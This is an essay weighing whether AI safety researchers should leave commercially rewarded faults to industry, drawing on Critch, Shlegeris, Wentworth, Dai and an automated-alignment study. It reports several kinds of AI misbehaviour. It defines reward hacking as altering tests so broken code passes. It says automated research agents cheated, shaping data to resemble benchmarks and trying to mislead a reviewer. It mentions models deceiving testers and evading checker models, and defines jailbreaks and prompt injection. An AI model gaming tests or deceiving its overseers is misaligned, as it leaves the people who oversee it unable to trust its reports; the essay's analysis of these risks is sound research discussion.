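# Should AI safety researchers skip problems that commercial development will solve anyway?

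## How researchers judge whether a safety problem needs them

AI safety researchers try to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse, or because a system pursues ends its developers never intended. They work in universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies and the companies that build the most advanced models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They have far more research areas to choose from than the one or two that a person can work on seriously. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, listed 105 technical areas of research on the reliability and security of AI and asked 53 experts to rate the ones they knew.

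A researcher deciding whether to work on a safety problem will soon encounter the argument that companies will fix the faults in their AI systems that cost them money, whether or not safety researchers help, so safety researchers should work on something else.

### The faults in question

The argument mostly concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers first train a model to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, then train it further to behave as they want. A common method for this second stage is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people judge the model's answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the answers those people prefer.

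A hallucination is a false or invented statement that a model presents as fact, such as a reference to a nonexistent court ruling. Reliability is how consistently a system does a task correctly across repeated runs and varied conditions, so a system that books the right flight nine times in ten is unreliable even if it never misstates a fact. A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection is an attack in which somebody else hides instructions in material the model reads, such as a web page, and those instructions turn the model against its user. Sycophancy is telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy or their interests. Reward hacking is getting a high score by exploiting the way a task is graded, as when a model that writes software alters the tests so that a broken program passes. Unauthorised actions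 are things an AI agent (a model that can operate software on its own) does without permission, such as deleting files or entering a computer system outside its task.

These faults overlap. *Emergent Strategic Reasoning Risks in AI* (2026) classifies sycophancy as a form of reward hacking because flattery is another way to win approval without doing the job. The two are better kept separate when the question is about commercial incentives, since customers may enjoy flattery but are unlikely to enjoy a program that only appears to work. Fixing one fault can also worsen another. According to *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, a model that is safer against one kind of attack may flatter more in ordinary conversation.

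### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

Many safety researchers and funders compare problems with a method from effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money or labour does the most good. The method came from Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy. The careers charity 80,000 Hours then developed a quantitative version, with help from the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford University research group that has since closed. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* gives these definitions:

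- Importance, or scale: how much better would the world become if people solved the problem?
- Tractability, or solvability: if people doubled the effort that now goes directly into the problem, what fraction of what remains would they solve?
- Neglectedness: how many people, or how much money, does the problem already have?

The product of a problem's importance, tractability and neglectedness is the good that one more person or dollar does. Let I be importance, the good that a complete solution would do. Let R be the resources now devoted to the problem, and p(R) the fraction of it that those resources solve. One more unit of resources then does I × p′(R) of good, where p′(R) is the slope of p at R. Multiplying and dividing by R gives I × [R × p′(R)] × (1/R). The middle term is roughly the fraction of the problem that doubling the effort would solve, which is tractability, and 1/R is neglectedness.

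Neglectedness matters because of diminishing returns. People tend to take the best opportunities first, so a newcomer to a crowded field is left with poorer ones. Coefficient Giving's *Strategic Cause Selection* illustrates how attention can be far out of proportion to importance. Cancer kills roughly eight times as many people as tuberculosis but gets about a hundred times as much research money, over $80 billion a year against $800 million.

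80,000 Hours designed its framework for choices as broad as that between global health and factory farming, but *How to choose which world problem to focus on* also recommends it to people already committed to an area who want to compare projects within it, such as malaria research and HIV research. AI researchers have used part of the framework. O'Brien and colleagues asked experts to rate research areas on importance and on tractability, meaning how much progress $10 million could buy. Neither rating measures whether someone else will soon fund the work anyway.

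### Why future effort matters

Researchers usually measure neglectedness by counting the people and money on a problem today. In *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, Oesterheld (2017) notes that importance, tractability and neglectedness multiply to expected value only under idealised definitions, which probably do not match how people apply these factors in practice. He also argues that present spending matters only so far as it helps to predict what extra resources would achieve. That prediction depends on the shape of the returns curve, which differs from problem to problem.

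Researchers also have to consider how neglected a problem will be later, because one that occupies ten people this year may occupy a thousand next year, once a company finds that it is losing customers over it. The researcher Feng therefore ties neglectedness to the future in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, arguing that a newcomer's work is less likely to duplicate that of others if they are unlikely to take up the area later. 80,000 Hours says it has no general method for problems that will attract much more effort later, and recommends considering the direction of resources as well as their present level. Its rules of thumb include asking whether markets, governments or other people with social aims can be expected to solve the problem, and how likely somebody else is to step in. In 2020, the AI researcher Andrew Critch scored areas of AI research on how neglected he expected them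 to be in a decade.

Commercial effort is also easy to miss because it often has another purpose. 80,000 Hours calls this indirect effort and gives the example of ageing, where most progress probably comes from biomedical research with other aims. In AI, an engineer who improves a customer-service product may contribute a good deal to reliability without being counted as a safety researcher. 80,000 Hours usually accounts for such effort under tractability rather than neglectedness, reasoning that for-profit firms will already have tried many of the promising approaches.

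Counts of published papers are a poor measure of how neglected a problem is, because companies may not publish all their research. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), only 4% of papers from corporate AI laboratories dealt with a group of high-stakes topics that included persuasion, medical and financial uses, coding errors and hallucinations. Taken alone, that figure makes hallucination look like an excellent problem for outside researchers. But Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, point out that a firm may withhold research to avoid helping competitors, or because nobody wants to write the paper. They looked at companies' incentives as well as their publications, and warned that funders who ignore what companies are likely to do may fund work that duplicates it.

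### The value of one team's work

What a researcher wants to know, then, is how much difference the work will make given everything that others will do. This is its counterfactual impact: the difference between what happens if the team does the work and what happens if it does not. As a formula:

value of the work = importance × (chance of a solution in time with the team − chance of a solution in time without the team)

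A problem is solved by default if a solution would arrive in time, and to the needed standard, without effort from people motivated by safety. "In time" means before the fault does the harm that makes it important. Using chances in this way matches 80,000 Hours' practice of scoring a 10% chance of solving a whole problem the same as solving a tenth of it for certain.

In an example with invented numbers, problem A has importance 1, and industry has a 95% chance of solving it in time. Problem B has importance 0.5, and industry has a 20% chance. A team working on either problem can remove 2% of the remaining chance that it won't be solved in time. On A, that chance is 5%, so the team reduces it by 0.1 percentage points, which is worth 0.1 when multiplied by A's importance. On B, it is 80%, so the team reduces it by 1.6 points, which is worth 0.8. The team does eight times as much good on B,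 although B is half as important.

Now let industry's chance on A vary and keep everything else fixed.

| Industry's chance of solving A in time | Value of the team's work on A | Compared with B (0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.02 | one fortieth |
| 95% | 0.1 | one eighth |
| 90% | 0.2 | one quarter |
| 80% | 0.4 | half |
| 60% | 0.8 | equal |
| 40% | 1.2 | one and a half times |

If the chance that industry will solve A is 60%, there is no longer a reason to leave A alone, and if the chance is lower, the advice to do so is wrong. Small errors in this estimate matter most when the estimate is high. A researcher who says 95% when the truth is 90% undervalues work on A by half, because the chance that A stays unsolved is 10% rather than 5%. The same five-point error on B, from 20% to 15%, changes the value of working on it by only about 6%.

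80,000 Hours scores problems on a logarithmic scale where two points stand for a factor of ten. It has reasonable confidence in a ranking only when the scores differ by at least four points, a factor of a hundred, and treats differences of three points or fewer as closer to a toss-up. An eightfold advantage for B is about 1.8 points. For B to have a hundredfold advantage, industry's chance of solving A would have to be 99.6%. That threshold is probably too strict here, because 80,000 Hours set it for comparing very different problems and says scores are more robust when the problems share a yardstick. Two faults in the same language model are closer to sharing one than malaria and nuclear war are. Even so, an eightfold advantage is modest when it rests on guessed probabilities.

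The 2% is also questionable. It stands in for tractability, and there is no reason to expect that to be the same for both problems. If company engineers have already tried the obvious ideas on A, an outside team may close much less than 2% of the remaining gap. The team might instead be unusually good at A, but with a 95% chance that industry solves A anyway, it would have to close 16% of the remaining gap to do as much good as on B. That would be hard but not absurd, given 80,000 Hours' estimate that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median. Coefficient Giving says it now puts significantly more weight on importance than it once did and will enter a crowded field when the stakes are high enough.

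Much also depends on what counts as a solution. 80,000 Hours warns that a motivated person can make a problem look more or less pressing by drawing its boundaries differently. The hallucination problem, for example, could count as solved when chatbots seldom invent facts in everyday use, or only when no model gives a hospital a dangerous falsehood. A company might have a 95% chance of achieving the first and a far smaller chance of achieving the second. A solution good enough to sell the product but not to prevent severe harm would meet only the first definition. The importance and the probability in the formula have to refer to the same definition. It is easy to mistakenly combine the importance of the hospital problem with the probability of solving the everyday one.

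### How industry may come to solve a problem

Industry's chance is really several chances, because a fault can disappear by different routes.

Commercial development can fix some faults as a by-product of making models more capable, meaning better at general skills such as reasoning, coding and recalling facts. A model that knows more has fewer gaps to fill with made-up facts, and one that reasons better may finish long tasks more consistently. How much this helps depends on what causes the fault. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* describes hallucination as a structural property of models that learn by predicting the next word. If that is correct, greater capability within the same design may make hallucinations rarer without eliminating them.

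Companies also solve some safety problems through deliberate product work, assigning staff and computing power to a fault because customers will pay for the improvement. Researchers first developed RLHF as a safety technique, but it also made models more helpful and drew a great deal of company research. Delaney and colleagues collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving human feedback and ten were about robustness, meaning good behaviour on unusual or hostile inputs such as jailbreaks. None was about the risks of many AI systems interacting or about controlling a model that its developer does not trust. The count is more than two years old and covers three firms, so it is better evidence of which work companies find attractive than of what they neglect now.

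A company may also fix a fault because it has led to a public failure, a lawsuit or a new regulation that threatens the company's reputation or legal standing. Delaney and colleagues treat reputation and regulation as incentives separate from usefulness. The distinction affects timing, because a company can improve a product before anyone is hurt, but pressure from incidents or law often builds only after someone has been. That may be soon enough for a fault that does small, frequent harm, such as inventing citations, but not for one whose first serious failure is the disaster researchers hoped to prevent.

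Counting several routes to a fix can make an optimistic forecast look safe. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a fault has a 60% chance of disappearing through greater capability, a 70% chance through product work and a 40% chance through outside pressure. If those chances are independent, all three routes fail only about 7% of the time, so industry has about a 93% chance of success. But they are seldom independent, because product work and outside pressure both require somebody, such as a customer, journalist or regulator, to notice the fault. If nobody can see it, both chances fall close to zero, and industry is left with the 60% chance from greater capability, the figure at which problems A and B in the earlier example came out equal.

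## The case for leaving commercially rewarded problems to industry

Advice to leave a problem to industry depends on a forecast of other people's work. Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, made numerical forecasts of this kind for ten areas of AI research. He scored how neglected each area was in 2015 and 2020, and how neglected he expected it to be in 2030. He counted an area as neglected if its technical progress fell well short of what he thought necessary, however much people talked about it. He also scored how much a contribution to each area would help existential safety, meaning the prevention of human extinction or something comparably bad caused by AI. He called the scores entirely subjective and said he had deferred to almost nobody in choosing them.

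| Research area (all scores out of ten) | Help to existential safety | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness: coping with conditions unlike those in training | 1 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations: the theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning: training several agents to interact | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
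| Preference learning: working out what people want | 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability: making a model's reasoning understandable | 8 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | 6 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice: using algorithms to make group decisions | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability: holding people and firms responsible for what AI systems do | 8 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

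Robustness in this sense is close to reliability, and RLHF is a form of preference learning, so two of the ten areas cover problems that people now suggest leaving to industry. Critch thought robustness was unlikely ever to become neglected "because myopic commercial incentives push so strongly in favor of progress on it". Technology companies can't release AI products and services without it. He wrote that preference learning has always been crucial to the advertising industry, and that if a new way of training AI replaced reinforcement learning, preference learning for the new method would soon follow.

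Critch also expected companies to take up interpretability, because developers who understand their systems can improve them faster. He still recommended that researchers work on it, since he rated its helpfulness to existential safety at eight. He therefore did not consider expected commercial interest enough reason to avoid an area.

Critch did not combine his scores, but multiplying help by neglect gives a rough idea of what drives his advice. With the neglect scores for 2020, interpretability gets 48, second only to accountability at 56. With the scores for 2030, it gets 16 and falls behind accountability, social choice, agent foundations and human–robot interaction. Robustness gets 3 for 2020 and 1 for 2030. Even if Critch were wrong about industry and robustness stayed as neglected as it was in 2015, it would get only 5. His low opinion of robustness research therefore comes much more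 from his belief that it does little for existential safety than from his forecast that companies will do it.

That belief can also be disputed on other grounds. Critch thinks companies will mostly use progress on robustness to release products sooner. Wei Dai has developed this worry into an argument that such work does harm. Paul Christiano replied to Critch that the progress could also make the released systems more reliable. Someone who agrees with Christiano can accept every neglect score in the table and still rank robustness well above where Critch does.

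### Problems with many people and many AI systems

Critch wanted more researchers to work on what happens when many people use many AI systems at once. He and a colleague, David Krueger, had described this earlier in 2020 in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, which treats the use of AI as people delegating tasks to machines. They say most technical work on catastrophic risk has concerned one person, or one organisation acting as a unit, delegating to one system.

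Companies have a reason to get that case right, since the person delegating is often the customer. But soon after they succeed, outsiders will want to own or share control of the powerful system, and its creators may disagree about how to use it. The creators can also make money by selling copies, and rival groups have reason to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this prediction the multiplicity thesis.

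They compare the possible result to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, a sudden plunge in American share prices that they attribute to competing traders' use of trading algorithms. Each trader presumably wanted a program that served its owner well, but better programs of this kind would not necessarily have prevented the crash.

Critch's discussion of side effects suggests why the pressure on companies weakens as more parties take part. If a system bungles a task, its user can complain. If it harms a bystander, courts can usually find somebody to punish. If the harm comes from the interaction of two firms' systems, neither firm is clearly responsible, and Critch thinks legal systems give such cases too little attention. Critch and Krueger also quote a 2007 paper by Matheny that describes extinction risks as market failures, because no individual benefits noticeably from paying to reduce them.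 Consistent with this pattern, none of the company papers that Delaney, Guest and Williams counted dealt with interacting AI systems.

Researchers don't necessarily have to prepare for these problems now. Critch and Krueger describe an optimistic view in which governments and firms could manage many powerful systems by ordinary agreement, as countries did with the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. Scientists discovered the damage in 1973, and countries signed the Montreal Protocol against those chemicals in 1987. Critch and Krueger don't try to settle whether that optimism is right, and they recommend technical preparation as a precaution. They also decline to rank the 29 research directions in their report, ARCHES, so it is evidence that commercial work leaves some problems out, but not an argument against working on robustness.

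Critch goes further and suggests that researchers can change which problems companies have reason to fix. He distinguishes consumer demand from governance demand, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. Lawmakers seldom require what looks technically impossible. A large company can plausibly say that nobody could meet a demand if the necessary technique is ten years of research away, but that excuse is harder to make once the technique exists. Critch considers developing such techniques in advance the most important thing a computer scientist can do for existential safety. On this account, a problem that the market ignores today might become one that companies must deal with, partly because someone outside industry worked on it first.

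### Predicting what companies will notice

Critch judged whole research areas, while Buck Shlegeris, another AI safety researcher, applied similar reasoning to the parts of alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to do what a person or institution wants. Shlegeris (2022) argues in *Takeoff speeds have a huge effect on what it means to work* that which work to choose depends on how suddenly AI becomes powerful.

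In the first scenario, artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly human abilities across the board, arrives abruptly. The danger would never look much more obvious beforehand than it did when he wrote, so people worried about extinction would have to do most of the alignment research themselves. They could treat alignment like any other technical problem and try to solve it.

If AI develops gradually, weaker systems will be important to the economy before AGI arrives, and many alignment problems will show up in them first, so industry will put a lot of work into those problems. Shlegeris describes safety researchers as then collaborating across time with a larger group of later researchers, who will be in charge of the powerful systems but may not be cautious enough or plan far enough ahead. Choosing a project therefore requires "sociological predictions about what things will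 be obvious to whom when".

Shlegeris had changed his mind about three techniques and had come to think that AI developers would obviously use simple versions of them without any prompting. In adversarial training, developers train a model on inputs designed to make it fail. In debate, AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer. Iterated distillation and amplification (IDA) uses copies of a model to help people with questions too hard for them alone, then trains a new model to imitate the combined result. He summarized his new view as "IDA is futurism, not a proposal", which he admitted was slightly exaggerated.

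He was less sure that developers would push the techniques to their limits, so his advice allows work on a problem that industry has taken up, if the researcher picks a part that industry will miss. For example, a company might use one model to check another's answers because this is cheaper than paying people, and stop improving the checker once customers are satisfied. A safety researcher could study whether the checker still works on a model that is trying to get past it.

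Events so far look more like the gradual case. Sycophancy, reward hacking and prompt injection all appear in products people use now, well before anybody has lost control of a superhuman system. But Shlegeris says only that *many* alignment problems will show up early, and a gradual arrival doesn't guarantee that the most dangerous ones will. The forecast also has to specify who notices, because an engineer may see a fault that the executive who sets the budget never hears about.

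### Where trial and error fails

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, reached a similar conclusion without forecasting what markets will do. Engineers in most fields use iterative design, meaning they build something, see what goes wrong and try again. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) writes, "In worlds where AI alignment can be handled by iterative design, we probably survive." He therefore argues that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on futures in which iterative design fails.

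Suppose, with invented numbers, that trial and error has a 70% chance of working for alignment. If it works, the risk of catastrophe is 2%, and if it fails, the risk is 50%. The total risk is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 50% = 16.4%, of which 15 points come from the cases where trial and error fails. Halving the risk in the cases where it works would remove 0.7 points, slightly less than the 0.75 points removed by cutting the risk in the other cases by a twentieth, from 50% to 47.5%.

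Companies fix costly faults largely by trial and error. They release a model, hear complaints and correct it. Wentworth's rule and the commercial argument therefore tend to exclude the same problems from safety research, but his account of how trial and error fails is also a reason to doubt some of the companies' fixes.

Wentworth mentions two well-known ways for iterative design to fail, a sudden jump in AI abilities and a model that behaves well to deceive its testers, but focuses on simpler ones. One is that people hide problems from themselves. In his example, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard improves while the software fails silently. Wentworth thinks RLHF works the same way, because people reward the answers that look good to them. Training removes some real faults, but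 it also favours whatever faults the judges regularly overlook. He regards RLHF as uniquely bad among alignment methods for this reason, and thinks the effect doesn't require a very capable model.

Trial and error also can't help people who don't know what to look for. Someone might ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator, get one that works perfectly, and never think to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and only decades of large-scale use could have revealed the damage it did. Asking an AI what to look for helps only if people can check the answer. Wentworth imagines a medieval lord who watches an enemy make gunpowder. One AI warns of an explosion, another describes a harmless ritual, and the lord doesn't know enough to tell which is right.

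Sometimes the goal itself is hard to measure. In an example Wentworth borrows from Christiano, a campaigner can find out by experiment how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not how to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for her.

If a chatbot invents a court case, the lawyer who can't find it will complain, which gives the company a reason to act. But if it subtly misreads a real case, the lawyer may not notice, and neither may the person rating answers during training. RLHF could then make invented cases rarer while making misreadings more convincing. A fall in complaints wouldn't show whether the chatbot had become more accurate or its errors had become harder to notice.

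The weakness in Wentworth's argument is its sharp division between futures where trial and error works and futures where it fails. In practice, trial and error works by degrees. Developers find some of a model's faults before release and miss the rest, and better methods can raise the share they find. In the example above, raising the chance that trial and error works from 70% to 72% would reduce risk by 0.96 points, a larger reduction than halving the risk in the futures where it already works would bring. A researcher studying hallucination could contribute, for instance, by finding out which false statements human judges miss and building tests that catch them. Wentworth might well count that as work on the cases where trial and error fails. If so, his rule helps researchers choose questions within a topic such as hallucination but gives them little reason to avoid the topic.

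He also anticipates the objection that organisations hide problems all the time and humanity has survived. He answers that it was hard to wipe out the human species with twentieth-century technology. This is a fair answer about extinction, but it also means that we can't use past experience to estimate how often hidden faults in AI will be catastrophic.

### AI systems that do safety research

A newer version of the argument is that if AI systems can find a fix for a well-measured fault in a day or two, a company needs very little incentive to have them do it. On this view, a person who looks for such fixes by hand then adds little.

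The most direct evidence comes from a study done through a fellowship programme at Anthropic. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave AI agents ten faults to reduce: sycophancy, jailbreaks, prompt injection, hallucination, reward hacking, deception, power seeking, social bias, privacy violations and concealing uncertainty. A version on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits "well-characterized". That restriction is important because the agents could work only on faults that somebody had already learned to measure.

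The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, and tried to improve much smaller open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone can download. The procedure went as follows:

1. Four agents surveyed the existing research on a fault.
2. Five other agents then worked on it in parallel. Each chose a method, wrote a short paper describing it and submitted the code to an automated reviewer.
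3. If the reviewer approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes on a single graphics processor.
4. A separate program scored the result on three to five benchmarks, which are standard tests, and the agents shared their scores and code.
5. The agents repeated this for up to 48 hours, or until they stopped making progress.

The score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

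share of the gap closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which falls to zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. Chen and colleagues chose this measure so that a method had to change the model's behaviour generally rather than suit one test. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark data, and the researchers kept one further benchmark hidden from them.

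For all ten faults, the top method on the agents' leaderboard beat the untrained model on that hidden benchmark. The methods that Chen and colleagues chose for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods reduced almost every fault when tested with Petri, an open-source tool that tests a model through simulated conversations with a hostile user.

For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety had up to eight hours each to propose a method. They submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. The agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. According to Anthropic's summary, the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. Chen and colleagues then started 30 new runs from the human ideas, but these did no better than runs where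 the agents chose their own starting point.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. The humans could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which will have scored well by luck. Even so, the agents were much less expensive, at about $4 an hour each compared with $150 an hour for each researcher. At those rates, five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960, excluding training hardware, and one person's eight hours cost $1,200.

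Chen and colleagues also tried something closer to what a company would do. They had Claude Sonnet 5, another Anthropic model, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, before most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best raised the early version's score in the Petri tests to 65%, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. That solution used about 2,400 training examples, while published methods for other models have used hundreds of thousands. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for Petri, the same tool that produced the final score, and the result covers only the ten faults.

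*A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) describes another success, an agent that reduced sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks with little human help. Anthropic reported the same year that its agents had outperformed human researchers on the open problem of training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. Its *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) connected that work with the problem of overseeing models smarter than people. Customers are not obviously asking for such oversight, so cheap automated research may extend to problems that the market does not reward, as long as somebody can score the results.

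The agents in the main study mitigated faults, but mitigation can be partial. Chen and colleagues removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, using sycophancy as the test case. Even with those parts in place, the agents closed only 23% of the gap in one comparison and 29% in another. The study also defines hallucination as making claims that a supplied source doesn't support, which leaves out facts that a model invents from memory. A company could therefore reproduce these results and still have a model that flatters people and makes things up.

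The agents also depended on earlier human work. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods had the model learn from its own non-flattering answers, which builds on a paper human researchers published in 2023. Without the survey of existing research, the agents closed 21% of the gap instead of 29%, though Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once. Researchers who studied sycophancy when it looked like industry would handle it therefore seem to have made the later automation more effective.

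Chen and colleagues found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Usually the agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a luckier score, but in some cases it built training data to resemble a benchmark or tried to mislead the automated reviewer. Only one cheating attempt reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result. The researchers warn that an agent trying harder to win might tamper with the scoring.

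Errors are harder to catch when a problem has no good measure of success. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that alignment includes vague tasks that people find hard to supervise. Automated research on those tasks could look convincing while containing systematic mistakes that neither people nor agents detect, leading developers to believe that an unsafe model was safe.

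Chen and colleagues still see a role for people in fixing these faults. They propose that people build or choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find. They also list kinds of research that would help with failures too new or too rare to have a benchmark, such as predicting which failures the next model will show. Even if agents take over the search for fixes to hallucination, people would still have plenty to do on the problem, starting with tests for the errors that existing benchmarks miss.

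### What the argument has to assume

Critch, Shlegeris and Wentworth disagree about a good deal, and none of them tells researchers simply to avoid whatever a company might fix. The simple version needs all of the following to be true of a particular fault:

1. Somebody who can affect the company's income or legal position will notice the fault.
2. The company will be able to fix it, and will do so even if the fix makes the product slower, dearer or less popular.
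3. The fix will be good enough to prevent severe harm as well as to satisfy customers.
4. The fix will come in time, and will keep working as models become more capable.
5. Help from safety researchers would make little difference to any of this.
6. The researcher has something more valuable to do, and is able to make progress on it.

The first four determine industry's chance of solving the problem by deliberate effort. Somebody who is 90% sure of each, given that the ones before it hold, should put that chance at 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 66%. In the earlier example of a team choosing between problems A and B, a 95% chance that industry would solve A made work on B eight times as valuable as work on A. At 66%, work on B would be only about 16% more valuable. The chance of a problem being solved would be somewhat higher for faults that also tend to disappear as models become more capable.

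Preventing severe harm can require much higher reliability than satisfying customers. A customer-service product that makes one serious error in a thousand conversations might sell very well. Critch considers AI systems that do something a million times, where a single failure would be catastrophic. If each operation is safe with probability p, the chance that all of them are safe is p multiplied by itself a million times, and p has to be about 99.99994% for that chance to reach even 55%.

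A fix may also fail on more capable models. Critch and Krueger warn that safety techniques that work today but fail on more powerful systems could give developers a false sense of security. The methods in the automated study worked on larger models, which is a modest test of whether they scale, but Chen and colleagues did not check whether the gains last after extensive further training on other tasks.

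The argument is least developed on whether researchers can make progress on the alternatives. A problem may be neglected because it is hard to define or measure, and the difficulties that keep companies away can stop safety researchers too. Critch rates accountability as the most neglected of his areas after agent foundations, but he also describes technical work on it as highly undeveloped and gives it the lowest score for how much a researcher would learn from it. In the example with problems A and B, the team could remove 2% of the remaining chance of failure on either problem. If it could remove only 0.25% on B, because nobody yet knows how to tell a good answer from a bad one, the eightfold advantage of working on B would disappear.

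## The case that work on these problems does harm

Critch expected companies to use progress on robustness mainly to release products sooner. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has written about AI risk for many years, generalizes a similar worry in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (2025). He argues that work on the safety problems company leaders already understand can do more harm than good, which is a stronger claim than that companies would do the work anyway.

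Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can see and understand it. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand, or in a blind spot that many people share. His argument has four steps:

1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI system, or allow others to, while a legible problem looks unsolved.
2. They may well deploy one with illegible problems unsolved, because they don't know that anything is wrong.
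3. Solving a legible problem therefore brings forward the day when somebody deploys AGI or superintelligence, AI far beyond human abilities.
4. An earlier date leaves researchers less time to solve the illegible problems.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that industry alone would take ten years to fix a legible problem and that leaders will wait for the fix. Meanwhile, researchers have a 5% chance each year of solving an illegible problem, or about 40% over the ten years. If safety researchers help industry finish in eight years, that chance falls to about 34%. Their help adds no safety on the legible problem, since leaders would have waited for that fix anyway.

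By the same reasoning, Dai thinks that making an illegible problem legible is almost as good as solving it, because leaders will then hold back until somebody has a solution. He ranks this above trying to solve illegible problems directly, since a company is unlikely to adopt a solution to a problem its leaders can't see. Work on a problem can also become harmful once that problem is legible and others remain hidden, because further progress on it leaves less time to work on the others. Dai thinks researchers should then move on, even though their institutions will tend to keep working on the legible problem.

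The idea came to Dai when he tried to work out why he felt bad that Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field, but he realised he wanted them working on the problems that leaders couldn't yet see.

### Problems that leaders may not see

Dai gave no examples of illegible problems at first, because he expected most readers to dismiss any example as not a real problem. He was more willing to name legible ones. For xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, he suggested "wokeness". For most companies, he suggested a model that says it wants to wipe out humanity or one that helps terrorists build biological weapons.

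He soon published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (2025), a list of problems he had spent years trying to explain. One is that human morality is often the product of status games, which amplify random parts of people's values with frightening results. Another is that AI could give people enormous power, for instance over space colonies or vast virtual worlds, which might corrupt their values or reveal how bad they already were. AI systems might also manipulate people without anyone intending it. After AGI, organisations could coordinate much better, which could let them grow far larger than they can today and concentrate power in a few of them. Dai's last item is the problem of illegible problems. Leaders make decisions about AI by checking the problems they know of, and he thinks convincing them that others probably exist may help more than explaining each one.

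Customers would report few of these faults, so companies have little commercial reason to look for them. But that doesn't show they are urgent. One commenter on Dai's argument thought people could deal with most of them after building AGI, as long as the AGI was corrigible, meaning that it let people correct it. Dai raised the problem of human morality, and the commenter agreed that this was a real drawback, because somebody has to decide when and how to correct the system.

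The same commenter suspected that researchers neglect many such problems for good reason. Dai cited a philosopher who considered the problems important but saw little interest in them among AI researchers. Dai took this lack of interest as a sign that the problems were illegible. This is weak evidence, since researchers would be just as uninterested in problems that didn't matter.

### Whether leaders wait

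Dai's argument assumes that leaders will hold back while they can see an unsolved problem. The commenter called this the halt assumption and doubted it, because alignment is visibly unsolved and nobody powerful is moving to halt AI development. In July 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", and about a week later the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another reader thought that competition would push leaders to deploy a system even if somebody showed them a 20% chance of catastrophe. But there is some evidence for the assumption. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved the planned release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

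Dai replied that his argument still works if "legible problems" becomes "problems that are actually likely to hold up deployment". That is a fair change, but it makes the claim much narrower. Companies have for years sold chatbots that invent facts, so a researcher who makes hallucinations rarer is probably not removing the last obstacle to a release, though hallucinations may still prevent some uses, such as unsupervised medical advice. The argument applies best to faults that would make leaders refuse to release a model. By Dai's own examples, these include jailbreaks that get a model to help with biological weapons, which could also kill a great many people before anyone builds AGI. One reader said the post had slightly reduced how much they cared about preventing AI-assisted attacks with such weapons.

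The result in the earlier example depends heavily on the halt assumption. Suppose that leaders who don't wait deploy on a fixed date, and that help from safety researchers makes the legible problem ten percentage points more likely to be fixed by then. If the two problems matter equally, the help does net harm only if the chance that leaders will wait is above about 61%. Anyone who thinks leaders usually deploy without waiting should therefore conclude that the help does more good than harm.

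Research on a legible problem can also slow deployment. A commenter suggested that studies that keep breaking defences against jailbreaks could support a more cautious policy. Dai's reasoning is an argument against a successful defence and for a successful attack, at least while leaders are paying attention.

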